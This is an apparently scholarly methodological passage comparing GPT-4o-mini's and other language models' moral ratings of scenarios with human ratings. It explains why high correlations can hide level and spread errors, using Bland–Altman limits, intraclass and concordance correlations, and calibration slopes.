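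The regression-based limits do not account for the diamond of possible values. For 11 of the 14 immoral acts, the lower limit is a difference that no two ratings on this scale could have. At an average of −3.3, for example, the lower limit is −1.99, but two ratings can differ by at most 1.4.

The model also seems to agree best with people about the worst acts because the scale ends at −4. People's mean rating for the shaken baby was −3.49, so the model could be at most 0.51 points harsher, and it was, answering −4 every time. Across the immoral acts, people's means were on average 1.25 points from the end of the scale, and the model's ratings covered 89% of that distance. For the moral acts, they covered 69% of an average distance of 1.01 points. The smaller gap near −4 is therefore not evidence that the model judges extreme acts more accurately.

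### Averages and single answers

The limits so far describe differences between the average rating from about 187 people and the average from ten model runs. Averaging removes most of the variation within an item. Bland and Altman warn that limits calculated from averaged readings are too narrow for single readings, and they show how to add the missing variance back. Brousseau et al. (2026) describe the repeated-measurements version of the method as widely used.

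For the scenarios, the average variance within an item is 2.61 for people and 0.22 for the model. Most of the model's variance comes from the one apparently reversed answer about the coat. Adding these variances back raises s from 1.01 to about 1.95, and the limits for one model answer against one person's rating become roughly −4.0 and 3.7. These limits are approximate because they assume a normal distribution on a scale with only nine points.

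Those limits look very wide, but Bland and Altman also point out that the repeatability of each method restricts how well the two can agree. If the established method varies a lot, even a perfect new one will not agree well with it. Two randomly chosen participants rating the same act would have limits of about −4.5 and 4.5, so one answer from GPT-4o-mini is typically a little closer to a given person's rating than another person's would be. This is because the model's answers hardly vary, so the comparison does not show that the model could stand in for a participant. A judge that always gave the mean human rating for each item would be closer still, even though its answers to an item would never vary.

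### From limits to a decision

Statisticians disagree about which range to report. The limits of agreement are a best estimate of where the central 95% of differences lie, but with few items they tend to cover slightly less than 95%. Some statisticians prefer a prediction interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the next difference, and others prefer a tolerance interval, which contains at least 95% of all differences with a stated level of confidence. Chatfield and colleagues' program offers all three. For the 30 scenarios, the limits are −2.12 and 1.83, the prediction interval runs from −2.24 to 1.95, and the tolerance interval with 95% confidence runs from −2.72 to 2.42. Here, treating good and bad acts separately moves the limits more than switching to either of the other intervals does.

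Researchers must judge how large a gap is acceptable, since none of these intervals determines it. Bland and Altman thought this should ideally happen before any data are collected. For example, two flow meters that differed by no more than 10 liters per minute would be interchangeable, because a difference that small would not change a patient's treatment, while a possible difference of 100 would probably make the new meter unacceptable. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, notes that setting such a threshold in advance may be harder for studies comparing raters of medical images than for studies comparing instruments.

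Moral ratings, unlike clinical measurements, don't inform a treatment decision that could determine how large a gap is acceptable. A researcher who tolerated gaps of up to half a point would reject GPT-4o-mini's rating on 24 of the 30 acts, and one who tolerated two points would accept all of them.

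## Intraclass and concordance correlation

Limits of agreement are in points on the rating scale, so readers cannot compare them directly with the correlations that most studies report. The intraclass correlation (ICC) and the concordance correlation have a maximum of 1, like r, but they also fall when one set of ratings is higher than the other or more spread out. Many methodologists prefer them for that reason. *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* reports a poll in which 28 of 35 experts on medical measurement agreed that a reliability study with continuous scores should calculate an ICC. The resulting standards also allow studies to report r with evidence that the measurements did not differ systematically.

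The intraclass and concordance correlations between people's and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 scenarios are both about .96. That is excellent by common guidelines, although the model's ratings typically differ from people's by 0.89 points.

### Three sources of variance

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. To estimate it, a researcher puts the ratings in a table with one row per item and one column per judge, and runs a two-way analysis of variance. This splits the variation into differences between items, differences between the judges' average ratings, and a residual that the row and column averages don't explain.

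Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, illustrated the method with four judges who each scored the same six targets. The judges ranked the targets similarly but scored them at very different levels. The handbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* lists the judges' average scores as 7.67, 2.50, 4.33 and 6.67. One target got a 9 from one judge and a 2 from another.

The analysis gives a mean square for each source, which is its variation divided by its degrees of freedom. Here the mean squares are 11.24 for targets, 32.49 for judges and 1.02 for the residual. Residual variation inflates the first two, so the estimates subtract it. With n items and k judges:

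item variance = (mean square for items − residual mean square) / k

judge variance = (mean square for judges − residual mean square) / n

residual variance = residual mean square

In the example these are 2.56, 5.25 and 1.02. The two main forms of the ICC differ only in whether the judge variance counts as error:

consistency = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + judge variance + residual variance)

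The consistency form, ICC(C,1), is .71, and the agreement form, ICC(A,1), is .29. The notation is from McGraw and Wong (1996), *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*.

### Consistency or agreement

Statisticians argued in the 1970s about whether the consistency form should exist. Bartko held that only agreement should be called rater reliability. Shrout and Fleiss called that restriction unwarranted and potentially misleading. If one judge scores every target and the researcher only wants to correlate the scores with another variable, the judge's harshness makes no difference, so consistency is the right measure.

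Their reasoning also applies to language models. A psychologist who has a model rate 500 stories, and then tests whether people remember the worse ones better, can ignore a constant difference between the model's ratings and people's. But if people rate 250 of the stories and the model rates the other 250, the psychologist needs the agreement form, because pooling the two halves would mix that difference with the differences between stories.

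Shrout and Fleiss tied the choice between consistency and absolute agreement to whether the judges are a random sample from a larger population or the only judges of interest. McGraw and Wong allowed any combination. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write that methodological articles still confuse the two questions, and argue that researchers should seldom if ever treat raters as fixed. Their argument fits poorly here because GPT-4o-mini was not drawn at random from a population of judges. The coefficient is the same either way, though. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain that treating raters as random or fixed changes only the interpretation, not the formula.

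### One judge or an average of several

Both formulas above describe the ratings of a single judge. If a study uses the average of k judges' ratings, the average-rater form divides the judge and residual variances by k. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, averaging four judges' ratings raises agreement from .29 to .62 and consistency from .71 to .91.

A researcher can easily report the reliability of averaged ratings when the conclusions are about single raters. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 targets seemed. The averaged ratings had a reliability of .90, but the researcher drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below .30.

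The single-rater form is the right one for comparing a model with human item means, even though both columns contain averages. The human item mean counts as one judge and the model's mean over its ten runs as the other, and the researcher wants to know whether one can replace the other. The average-rater form, which is .98 on the 30 scenarios, gives the reliability of the average of the human and model ratings, and hardly anyone plans to use that average.

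The average-rater form is useful for the human ratings. The standard deviations that Schröder and colleagues published give an agreement ICC of about .77 for one participant and .998 for the average of roughly 187. The expected agreement between one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one participant's rating is about .85.

### The thirty scenarios

With only two judges, the variance components reduce to simpler expressions:

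consistency = 2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances)

absolute agreement = 2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances + squared difference of means − chance allowance)

The chance allowance is the variance of the differences divided by the number of items. It removes the part of the gap between the means expected from randomly sampling items.

The covariance between people's item means and the model's ratings is 11.16, and the variances are 8.62 and 14.72. The consistency ICC is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the variances, 22.33 / 23.34, or .957. The squared difference of means is 0.02 and the chance allowance is 0.03, so the agreement ICC is also .957. Pearson's r divides the covariance by the product of the standard deviations, while the consistency ICC divides it by the average of the two variances, which is larger whenever the spreads differ. The drop from r = .991 to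 .957 therefore comes entirely from the model's wider spread. A constant difference in level would not change the consistency ICC.

Koo and Li classify values below .5 as poor, from .5 to .75 as moderate, from .75 to .9 as good and above .9 as excellent. They want readers to apply the labels to the 95% confidence interval and not to the estimate alone. With Shrout and Fleiss's formula, the interval for consistency runs from .91 to .98, so GPT-4o-mini counts as excellent even at the lower end. (The formula assumes normally distributed ratings, which two clusters of acts are not, so the interval is rough.)

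A high agreement ICC is easy to get on these items. A judge that answers 4 for every moral act and −4 for every immoral one has an agreement ICC of .94, even though its ratings differ from people's by an average of 1.12 points.

### Lin's concordance correlation

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, based his coefficient on the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two readings are equal. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, writes it as r times a penalty:

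concordance = r × C, where C = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The sum v + 1/v is 2 if the standard deviations are equal and larger otherwise, so C is 1 only if both the means and the standard deviations match.

For the 30 scenarios, v + 1/v is 2.072 and u² is 0.002, so C is .9643 and concordance is .9909 × .9643, or .956. This is almost the same as the agreement ICC because the formulas differ little. Concordance lacks the chance allowance, and Lin's variances divide by n instead of n − 1.

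*Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (2025) gives the definition in a form that is easier to interpret:

concordance = 1 − (mean squared error / mean squared error expected if the ratings were independent)

The denominator, 22.59, is the average mean squared error if the model's 30 ratings were shuffled randomly among the acts. GPT-4o-mini's actual mean squared error is 1.00, about 4% of that, so its concordance is .956.

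### Making people half a point more severe

Unlike r, concordance and the agreement ICC should fall when the level of one set of ratings changes, and they do when the change is drastic. Halving all the model's ratings and subtracting 2, so that nothing is rated good, leaves r at .991 but lowers concordance to .64 and the agreement ICC to .65.

Smaller shifts barely register. Subtracting the same amount from every human item mean, so that people are more severe about everything, gives these values:

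| People's ratings | r | Agreement ICC | Concordance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | .991 | .957 | .956 | 1.00 |
| Half a point more severe | .991 | .953 | .951 | 1.10 |
| One point more severe | .991 | .929 | .927 | 1.71 |

A half-point shift lowers concordance by .005, which a study that rounds to two decimals would report as a change from .96 to .95. The full-point shift raises the mean squared error by 70%, yet the ICC is still excellent on Koo and Li's scale. (The full-point row is only arithmetic, because four of the immoral acts would fall below −4.)

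The effect is small partly because of the direction of the shift. GPT-4o-mini's average was already 0.15 points lower than people's, so lowering people's ratings by half a point leaves the model's average 0.35 points higher. If people had been half a point more lenient, concordance would have been .94, and if they had been a full point more lenient, it would have been .90. People's ratings would have to be 1.3 points more severe for concordance to fall to .90.

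Most of the effect comes from the spread between items. A shift adds the same amount to the mean squared error as to the error expected after shuffling. For the half-point shift, that amount is 0.10, which is a tenth of the mean squared error but less than half a percent of the shuffled error, so the ratio of the first to the second rises only from 4.4% to 4.9%. The shuffled error is large because the items range from a shaken baby to a rescued kitten, and it would be large for any judge that used the whole scale.

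MedCalc's manual gives a stricter scale for concordance, proposed by McBride, on which values below .90 are poor, .90 to .95 moderate, .95 to .99 substantial and above .99 almost perfect. On that scale, GPT-4o-mini's concordance is substantial as published and after the half-point shift, and moderate after the full-point shift. The stricter labels lower the grade without making the coefficient more sensitive to level.

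### Eight mild acts

The same shift has a much larger effect when people rate the items almost alike. Suppose a study uses eight minor lapses, such as arriving late or forgetting a reply, and people's mean ratings are −0.2, −0.4 and so on down to −1.6. A model rates them −0.15, −0.45, −0.65, −0.75, −0.95, −1.25, −1.45 and −1.55. Each of its ratings is 0.05 points from people's mean for that item, and its average is the same as theirs.

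| People's ratings | r | Agreement ICC | Concordance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .994 | .995 | .994 | 0.00 |
| Half a point more severe | .994 | .655 | .625 | 0.25 |
| One point more severe | .994 | .324 | .295 | 1.00 |

Half a point now takes concordance from .994 to .625. Shuffling the original ratings would produce a mean squared error of only 0.42, because no two acts are far apart, and a shift that adds 0.25 to it is no longer negligible. When two sets of ratings differ only by a constant, the relation is simple:

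concordance = 1 / (1 + shift² / (2 × variance between items))

A one-point shift gives a coefficient of .94 with the variance of people's ratings in the 30 scenarios and .30 with the variance of the eight lapses.

### Good and bad acts separately

The 30 scenarios contain two narrow sets of their own, and splitting them shows the same dependence in real ratings.

| Items | r | Consistency ICC | Agreement ICC | Concordance | Mean squared error |
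|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | .99 | .96 | .96 | .96 | 1.00 |
| 16 moral acts | −.09 | −.09 | −.03 | −.03 | 0.68 |
| 14 immoral acts | .56 | .35 | .06 | .05 | 1.38 |

(An ICC cannot be negative as a share of variance, but its estimate from a sample can be.)

The coefficients are lowest for the moral acts, where the model's error is smallest. For the immoral acts, the agreement form is useful because the gap between .35 and .06 reflects the model's harsher ratings overall.

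Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend looking for this gap as a warning sign of systematic bias. They advise calculating the consistency, agreement and older one-way forms together. If the three values are nearly equal, systematic bias is probably absent. If consistency is clearly higher, they recommend confirming the bias with an F-test, which divides the mean square for judges by the residual mean square.

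Their check detects the bias within each cluster. F is 37 for the moral acts and 117 for the immoral ones, where a value near 1 would indicate no bias. On all 30 items, however, all three forms are .957 and F is 0.66. The check assumes that each judge has one constant bias, but GPT-4o-mini's errors on good and bad acts have opposite signs, so they cancel. A researcher who followed the advice would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o-mini has no systematic error, and could cite the result as the evidence that the COSMIN standards require alongside r.

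### Which comparisons the coefficients support

Koo and Li recommend testing at least 30 varied subjects, and warn that a low ICC, like a low r, can reflect a lack of variety among the subjects instead of disagreement between raters. This advice suits clinicians, who usually want to know whether an instrument can tell patients apart. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* defines reliability as the ability of an instrument to distinguish between patients or objects in a given population. Someone who wants to know whether a model can tell atrocities from favors should therefore include both. The .96 shows that the model can, but not whether its −3.9 means the same thing as people's −2.9.

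A shift between model and human ratings lowers the coefficients more when the items have similar severity, as in a study that needs 20 comparable minor offenses, than when they range from murder to charity. A study of similar items needs more items, since *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* notes that estimates of concordance tend to be less precise when concordance is low.

These coefficients are also useful for comparing several models on one set of items with one set of human ratings, but a higher value need not mean a smaller error. For example, suppose two judges' ratings correlate perfectly with people's and have the right mean, but one judge spreads its ratings 30% too widely and the other 30% too narrowly. Their mean squared errors are identical, but concordance is .967 for the first judge and .940 for the second, because a wider spread also raises the error expected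 if the ratings were shuffled. *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (2019) is named for this relation, in which one mean squared error can go with many values of concordance, and one value of concordance with many mean squared errors. Giving higher values to judges with too much spread is a drawback for moral ratings, since too much spread is GPT-4o-mini's main fault on these scenarios.

Concordance values from different item sets are not comparable. *Data harmonisation for information fusion in digital healthcare*, a review, describes concordance as measuring how large the gap between two groups of data is. Concordance measures this gap relative to the spread of the data, which depends on the items the researchers chose. GPT-4o-mini on the 30 scenarios and the imaginary model on the eight lapses, after the one-point shift, both have a mean squared error of 1.00, but the concordance is .96 for GPT-4o-mini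 and .30 for the imaginary model.

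## Calibration slope and intercept

If GPT-4o-mini's ratings are too spread out, a researcher could compress them before using them. Regression gives the amount. It fits the straight line that predicts people's item means from the model's ratings with the smallest squared error:

human item mean = intercept + slope × model rating

A calibration line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 leaves every rating unchanged. Any other pair of values defines a correction, and applying it to the model's ratings is called recalibration.

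### The line for the thirty scenarios

For the 30 scenarios that people and GPT-4o-mini both rated, the line is:

human item mean = 0.19 + 0.76 × model rating

The slope follows from the correlation and the two standard deviations:

slope = r × (standard deviation of human item means / standard deviation of model ratings)

The calibration slope is .991 × 2.94 / 3.84, or 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.80. The intercept makes the calibration line pass through the average human and model ratings.

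Recalibration reduces the standard deviation of the differences between model and people from 1.01 to 0.40, and the mean squared error from 1.00 to 0.15. The gain is uneven across acts:

| What Person X did | GPT-4o-mini | After recalibration | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housed a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.89 | 3.14 | 3.40 |
| Turned down a well-paid job at a weapons maker | 3.86 | 3.12 | 2.40 |
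| Gave away his coat in the cold | 3.04 | 2.49 | 3.09 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | −3.47 | −2.44 | −2.36 |
| Executed a squad of surrendering troops | −4.00 | −2.84 | −2.49 |
| Shook a crying baby until it nearly died | −4.00 | −2.84 | −3.49 |

Recalibration moves the model's rating of the coat item further from the human rating, because the original match was a coincidence. The troops and baby items both get −2.84, although people rate them a full point apart, because the model gave them equal ratings and no rescaling can separate those. The recalibrated ratings can only run from −2.84 to 3.22, and ten of the 30 human item means lie outside that range.

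### Reading a slope and an intercept

A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates differences between acts, and a slope above 1 means that it understates them. With a slope of 0.76, two acts that the model rates four points apart are on average about three points apart for people. Exaggeration also occurs beyond these 30 items. Ohio State University reports that, in a study of 60 scenarios, two OpenAI models tended to rate good acts better and bad acts worse than people did.

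The slope also depends on r. If a model's ratings have the same spread as people's but correlate with them at only .7, the slope is 0.7. For the slope to be 1 at that correlation, the model's ratings would need a spread 30% narrower than people's, so a slope of 1 is not evidence of equal spread.

A judge can also have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 without being good. A judge that gives every moral act 2.99 and every immoral act −2.75, the average human ratings for the two groups, has exactly that slope and intercept. Its root mean squared error is 0.37 points, slightly less than the 0.39 of the recalibrated GPT-4o-mini.

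The intercept is the expected human rating of an act that the model rates 0. If the slope is 1, the intercept equals the level difference with the sign reversed. Otherwise it also depends on where the scale has its zero. For example, adding 5 to every rating changes the −4 to 4 scale to a 1 to 9 scale. The slope is still 0.76, but the intercept is now 1.40, and it predicts the human rating for a model rating of 0, which the new scale doesn't include. An intercept is only easy to interpret when 0 is the midpoint of the scale.

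### Two directions, two slopes

Regressing the model's ratings on people's ratings gives a slope of 1.29. This also shows that the model's ratings are too extreme, but a reader who mistook it for the calibration slope would conclude that they were not extreme enough.

The product of the two slopes is r². When r is close to 1, each slope is nearly the reciprocal of the other, as with 1.29 and its reciprocal, about 0.77. At lower correlations, this no longer holds. If two sets of ratings have equal spread and correlate at .6, both slopes are 0.6, and a researcher could describe either set as exaggerated.

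A published slope is therefore ambiguous unless the study names the outcome variable. When Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's predictions with survey answers about family values in 32 countries, they reported r = .60 and a slope of .49 but did not say which variable was the outcome. If the human means were the outcome, the model's predictions were about 22% more spread out than people's answers. If the predictions were the outcome, they were about 18% less spread out. A researcher who wants to correct a model's predictions needs the slope with the human means as the outcome.

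### Noise in the model's ratings

Random variation in the predictor flattens a regression line. Run-to-run noise in the model's item means has this effect:

observed slope = slope without noise × (model variance without noise / observed model variance)

Noise in people's item means doesn't bias the slope, but it makes the slope less certain. Across all 30 items, run-to-run noise in the model's ratings is so small that removing it would raise the slope by only 0.001. The model's ratings are much closer together among the 16 moral acts, so noise makes up about two fifths of their variance. Nearly all of that noise comes from the apparently reversed answer about the coat.

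Errors-in-variables regression corrects for the flattening. A researcher who knows the noise variance can make the correction by dividing the observed slope by the ratio in brackets. Deming regression, a common version, needs only the ratio of the noise variances in the two sets of ratings, but it treats all the scatter around the line as measurement noise. That would be wrong here, because sampling of participants and variation between runs account for only about a sixth of the scatter. The rest is real disagreement between the model and people about particular acts.

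The flattened slope is also better for prediction if the ratings to be corrected are as noisy as those used to fit the line. A line fitted to averages of ten answers is slightly too steep for correcting single answers.

### Testing both numbers at once

For the 14 immoral acts alone, the line is:

human item mean = 3.40 + 1.59 × model rating

The 95% confidence interval for the slope (0.1 to 3.1) includes 1, and the interval for the intercept (−2.3 to 9.1) includes 0. A researcher who tested the two separately would find no evidence of miscalibration, although the model rated all 14 acts more harshly than people did.

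The separate tests fail to reject a slope of 1 or an intercept of 0 because the model's ratings of these acts are all near the bottom of the scale, far from 0, where the line's intercept is. A steeper line with a higher intercept fits almost as well as a flatter line with a lower one, so neither number is certain on its own. But a line with both a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 fits poorly.

A joint test of the slope and intercept compares the squared errors of the raw ratings with the squared errors around the fitted line. For the immoral acts, these sum to 19.3 and 1.8. The difference, divided by 2 for the slope and intercept, is 8.7, and the remaining error, divided by its 12 degrees of freedom, is 0.15. The ratio of the two, F, is 58, and anything above 3.9 would be significant at the 5% level. For all 30 acts, F is 80.

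### The empty middle of the scale

The slope of 0.76 for the full set comes almost entirely from the difference between the moral and immoral groups. The centers of the two groups are 5.74 points apart in the human ratings and 7.55 points apart in the model's, and 5.74 / 7.55 is 0.76. Within the groups, the slopes are −0.10 and 1.59.

Because the data form two clusters, they cannot establish whether the relation between model and human ratings is linear. A step function that predicts one human rating for every act the model rates as good and another for every act it rates as bad fits these data slightly better than the line does. For an act that the model rates 1, the line predicts a human mean of 0.95 and the step function predicts 2.99, and the data don't favor either prediction.

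The line may be wrong for neutral acts. It implies that GPT-4o-mini would rate them slightly lower than people do, whereas the models in the study of 60 scenarios, which included neutral acts, tended to rate them higher. Those were different models, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but a researcher should not use the line in the middle of the scale without ratings from that range.

### The case for correlation

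One defense of the usual practice of reporting r is that errors in level and spread can be corrected with two numbers, which a small human sample is enough to estimate. A straight-line correction can't improve r, so on this view r measures the part of the error that matters, which is the part this correction can't remove. Dillion and colleagues tested several models on 72 of the original scenarios. Qwen-3-32B and GPT-4o-mini both correlated with people at .97, but GPT-4o-mini's mean squared error was two and a half times as large. After recalibration the two would be about equally accurate.

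The sample can be small. With human ratings for only three moral and three immoral acts like those in the set, the fitted line's prediction for another such act would be off by about 0.46 points on average, compared with 1.00 without correction.

Survey researchers have developed a more careful form of this argument. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls it statistical calibration: people and a model answer the same questions, the researcher estimates the model's error from the shared answers, and a correction term called a rectifier removes that error from the final estimate. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies a variant of one such method, prediction-powered inference, to simulated surveys. To estimate the average human rating of a large pool of stories, for instance, the model would rate all of them and people would rate a random few:

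estimate = λ × (model's average over the pool) + average of (human rating − λ × model rating) over the few

The second term is the rectifier, and λ sets how much weight the model's ratings get. If the pool is much larger than the human-rated sample, the best λ is the calibration slope, and the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times the variance from the human ratings alone. With r = .991, each human-rated story gives as much precision as about 55 human-rated stories would without the model.

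*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested corrections of this kind on three longitudinal data sets. Uncorrected simulations were consistently biased, and correcting them with a small set of human responses cut the bias to below 5% and improved precision. In experiments with 1,000 human responses, though, the best balance came from using 60% to 80% of them for the correction.

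The factor of 55 also depends on the mix of items. In a pool of only immoral acts, where r is .56, each human-rated story would count as about 1.5 stories. In a pool of only moral acts it would count as 1.0, so the model would add nothing. In surveys, the relevant correlation is often between each person's answers and the model's guesses about that person. When Dillion and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the demographic details of real respondents, that correlation was .28, which would increase the effective sample by less than a tenth.

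Language models' predictions of experimental effects are also well ordered but poorly scaled. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects correlated at .85 with the real ones. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, but low for field experiments.

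In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated participants completed the same five experiments as the real participants. Effect sizes from simulations built from interviews, surveys or short personal descriptions correlated with the human ones at .91 to .94, but were typically about five times too large. Dividing by five would help, but it would not fix the results of the fifth experiment, where simulations built from demographics produced a positive effect (0.23) and those built from survey answers produced a negative one (−0.16), because a constant factor cannot correct a wrong sign. Five experiments are also few for estimating such a factor.

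### The line on reworded scenarios

The defense assumes that a line fitted to old items also holds for new ones. The reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues can test this assumption. The researchers argued that a language model generalizes to similar wording rather than similar meaning, so its ratings would stay the same when rewording changed people's ratings.

| Rater | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating | Correlation with people on reworded items |
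|---|---|---|---|
| People | .54 | 2.20 | |
| GPT-3.5 | .89 | 0.75 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | 0.42 | .53 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | .80 | 1.18 | .64 |
| Centaur | .83 | 1.25 | .61 |

Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. That training made little difference here. Llama and Centaur did best, and after correction for multiple testing, their correlations between ratings of the original and reworded acts were not significantly different from people's .54. Schröder and colleagues therefore tested these two models further by predicting each act's reworded rating from its original one. Separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a single shared line for Llama (p = .007) and for Centaur (p = .003).

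Recalibrating GPT-4o-mini's ratings on the original scenarios does not make them accurate on the reworded ones. A line fitted to the original scenarios has a typical error of 0.39 points on those scenarios and 2.25 on the reworded ones. That is better than the raw ratings' error of 3.0, but rating every reworded act 0 would give an error of only 1.3. A line fitted to the reworded scenarios has a slope of 0.19 instead of 0.76. The correlation of .99 on the original scenarios did not indicate that the calibration would fail on the reworded ones.

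### Were the new items too confusing?

In their 2026 reply, Dillion and colleagues supported their objection to these items with new data. They rewrote 72 original scenarios, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the person acted on purpose. Participants then rated how moral and how confusing each scenario was. The average confusion score was 2.70 for Schröder and colleagues' reworded items, 1.58 for the reply's new items and about 1.45 for the originals in both sets. If participants used the same scale as the models, from 1 (perfectly clear) to 7 (extremely confusing), even 2.70 is closer to clear than to confusing.

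On the clearer new items, the models' correlations with people were .89 for GPT-3.5, .94 for GPT-4o-mini and .95 for both GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B. Their absolute errors were not significantly larger than on the originals. This is good evidence that correlations can stay high on new scenarios with new meanings. Small drops still matter for recalibration, because a refitted line leaves 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. For GPT-4o-mini, the fall from .97 to .94 raises that share from 6% to 12%, and for GPT-3.5, the fall from .97 to .89 raises it to 21%.

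The reply is weaker as an explanation of the earlier failure. On Schröder and colleagues' items, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded version than for the original. Controlling for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63, and also controlling for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But its confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the 30 pairs are compatible both with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original. Dillion and colleagues also concede that disagreement among people partly reflects how contested an act is, so controlling for it may remove a real difficulty for the models along with the noise.

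After recalibration, GPT-4o-mini's ratings are still off by more than three points on seven of the 30 reworded items. Only one of these, an elevator door closing on an elderly mosquito, is nonsense. The other six describe things that could happen: paying off debts before buying food for one's children, shaving an elder, looking for the key to a briefcase one has found, running a marathon to win, shielding one's money from falling debris, and campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners. People rated the campaign −1.35 and the model rated it 3.81, compared with 3.86 when the convictions were wrongful. With about 187 raters, the standard error of that human mean is roughly 0.2, so disagreement among people cannot explain the five-point gap.

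The two studies also differ in how they varied their items. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning while keeping the wording nearly fixed, and a model that follows wording should fail on such items. Dillion and colleagues set out to change both, so their items may have given the models more cues. Experiments in moral psychology often resemble the first design, since a researcher isolating the effect of intention will write two stories that differ only in the words about intention. The correlation on a broad set of everyday acts is a poor guide to how well a model will do in such an experiment.

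### Sampling from the new items

A researcher can avoid the problem by drawing the calibration sample at random from the new items. The correction is then valid however the model behaves, but it may help little. After GPT-4o-mini's line is refitted on the reworded scenarios, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for giving every act the human average. Each human-rated story would then provide as much information as about 1.4 stories without the model, instead of 55.

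The researcher also cannot know this in advance. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats this as a cold-start problem, because the best number of people to ask about each question depends on how human and model answers relate, and nobody has observed that relation for a new survey. It predicts the difficulty of each question from earlier surveys that both people and models answered, and uses those predictions only to divide up the human sample. The final estimate still rests on new human answers, so a bad prediction makes it less precise but does not bias it.

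## What studies found when they measured levels and spread

On the 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini rates good acts higher and bad acts lower than people do, and its answers to the same item hardly vary. This is weak evidence for a general pattern because it comes from only 30 scenarios and one small model from 2024. Several other studies have measured more than the correlation, using different scenarios, models and countries.

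### Sixty situations and 940 people

In 2025, Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and his colleagues published a paper in *Scientific Reports* on the difference between correlation and agreement. Grizzard's earlier work had supplied one of the five scenario sets in the 2023 study. The team collected ratings from 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the averages with ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (the model from the 2023 study) and the newer GPT-4o.

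Ohio State University's summary of the paper describes the two sets of ratings as highly correlated but reports "clear, meaningful gaps" on 52 of the 60 situations. It does not give the size of the gaps or the rule for calling one meaningful. The count depends heavily on that rule, because with hundreds of raters an item's mean is precise enough for a statistical test to detect a gap too small to matter.

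The number of mismatches depends on the rule for counting them. Across the 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differ from people's by more than sampling error can explain on 27 (90%), by more than half a point on 24 (80%) and by more than a full point on 12 (40%). Grizzard's count is 52 situations (87%). If his models erred about as much as GPT-4o-mini did, either a significance test or a threshold a little under half a point would give about 87%. The count alone therefore doesn't show that the models were badly wrong on those 52 situations.

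Both models tended to rate good and neutral acts better than people did and bad acts worse. GPT-4o-mini made the same errors on the good and bad acts in the 30 scenarios, which included no neutral ones. Stretching the scale around its midpoint can't fully explain these errors, because it would leave a rating of zero unchanged, and the models rated neutral acts higher than people did.

Grizzard and his colleagues also found that one model gave only nine different scores to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. With nine scores, at least 171 of the 1,770 possible pairs of situations must be tied, and with 16 scores, at least 84 must be. At most six pairs are tied in the human averages, so many pairs of situations have different human averages but the same score from a model.

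Part of this contrast comes from averaging. A single participant on a scale from −4 to 4 also has only nine scores to choose from, but the average of 100 such ratings can take hundreds of values. A model's rating will look coarse by comparison if it comes from one answer. On the 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings, each an average of ten answers, take 23 different values, compared with 30 for people. But those 23 values still cluster near the two ends of the scale, so averaging removes most of the exact ties without reproducing the distinctions that people make.

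### Four models on 144 scenarios

The 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues is the best source on newer models, because it reports the mean squared error as well as r. The researchers collected human ratings of 72 original scenarios and 72 rewritten ones, and compared them with ratings from four models. The newest model was a version of GPT-5 dated August 2025.

The mean differences in this table are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. A negative number means that the model was harsher than people on average.

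| Model | Scenarios | r | Mean squared error | Mean difference (model minus people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | .97 | 1.56 | −0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | Rewritten | .89 | 2.29 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | .97 | 1.32 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rewritten | .94 | 1.43 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 | Original | .98 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | Rewritten | .95 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Original | .97 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
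| Qwen-3-32B | Rewritten | .95 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

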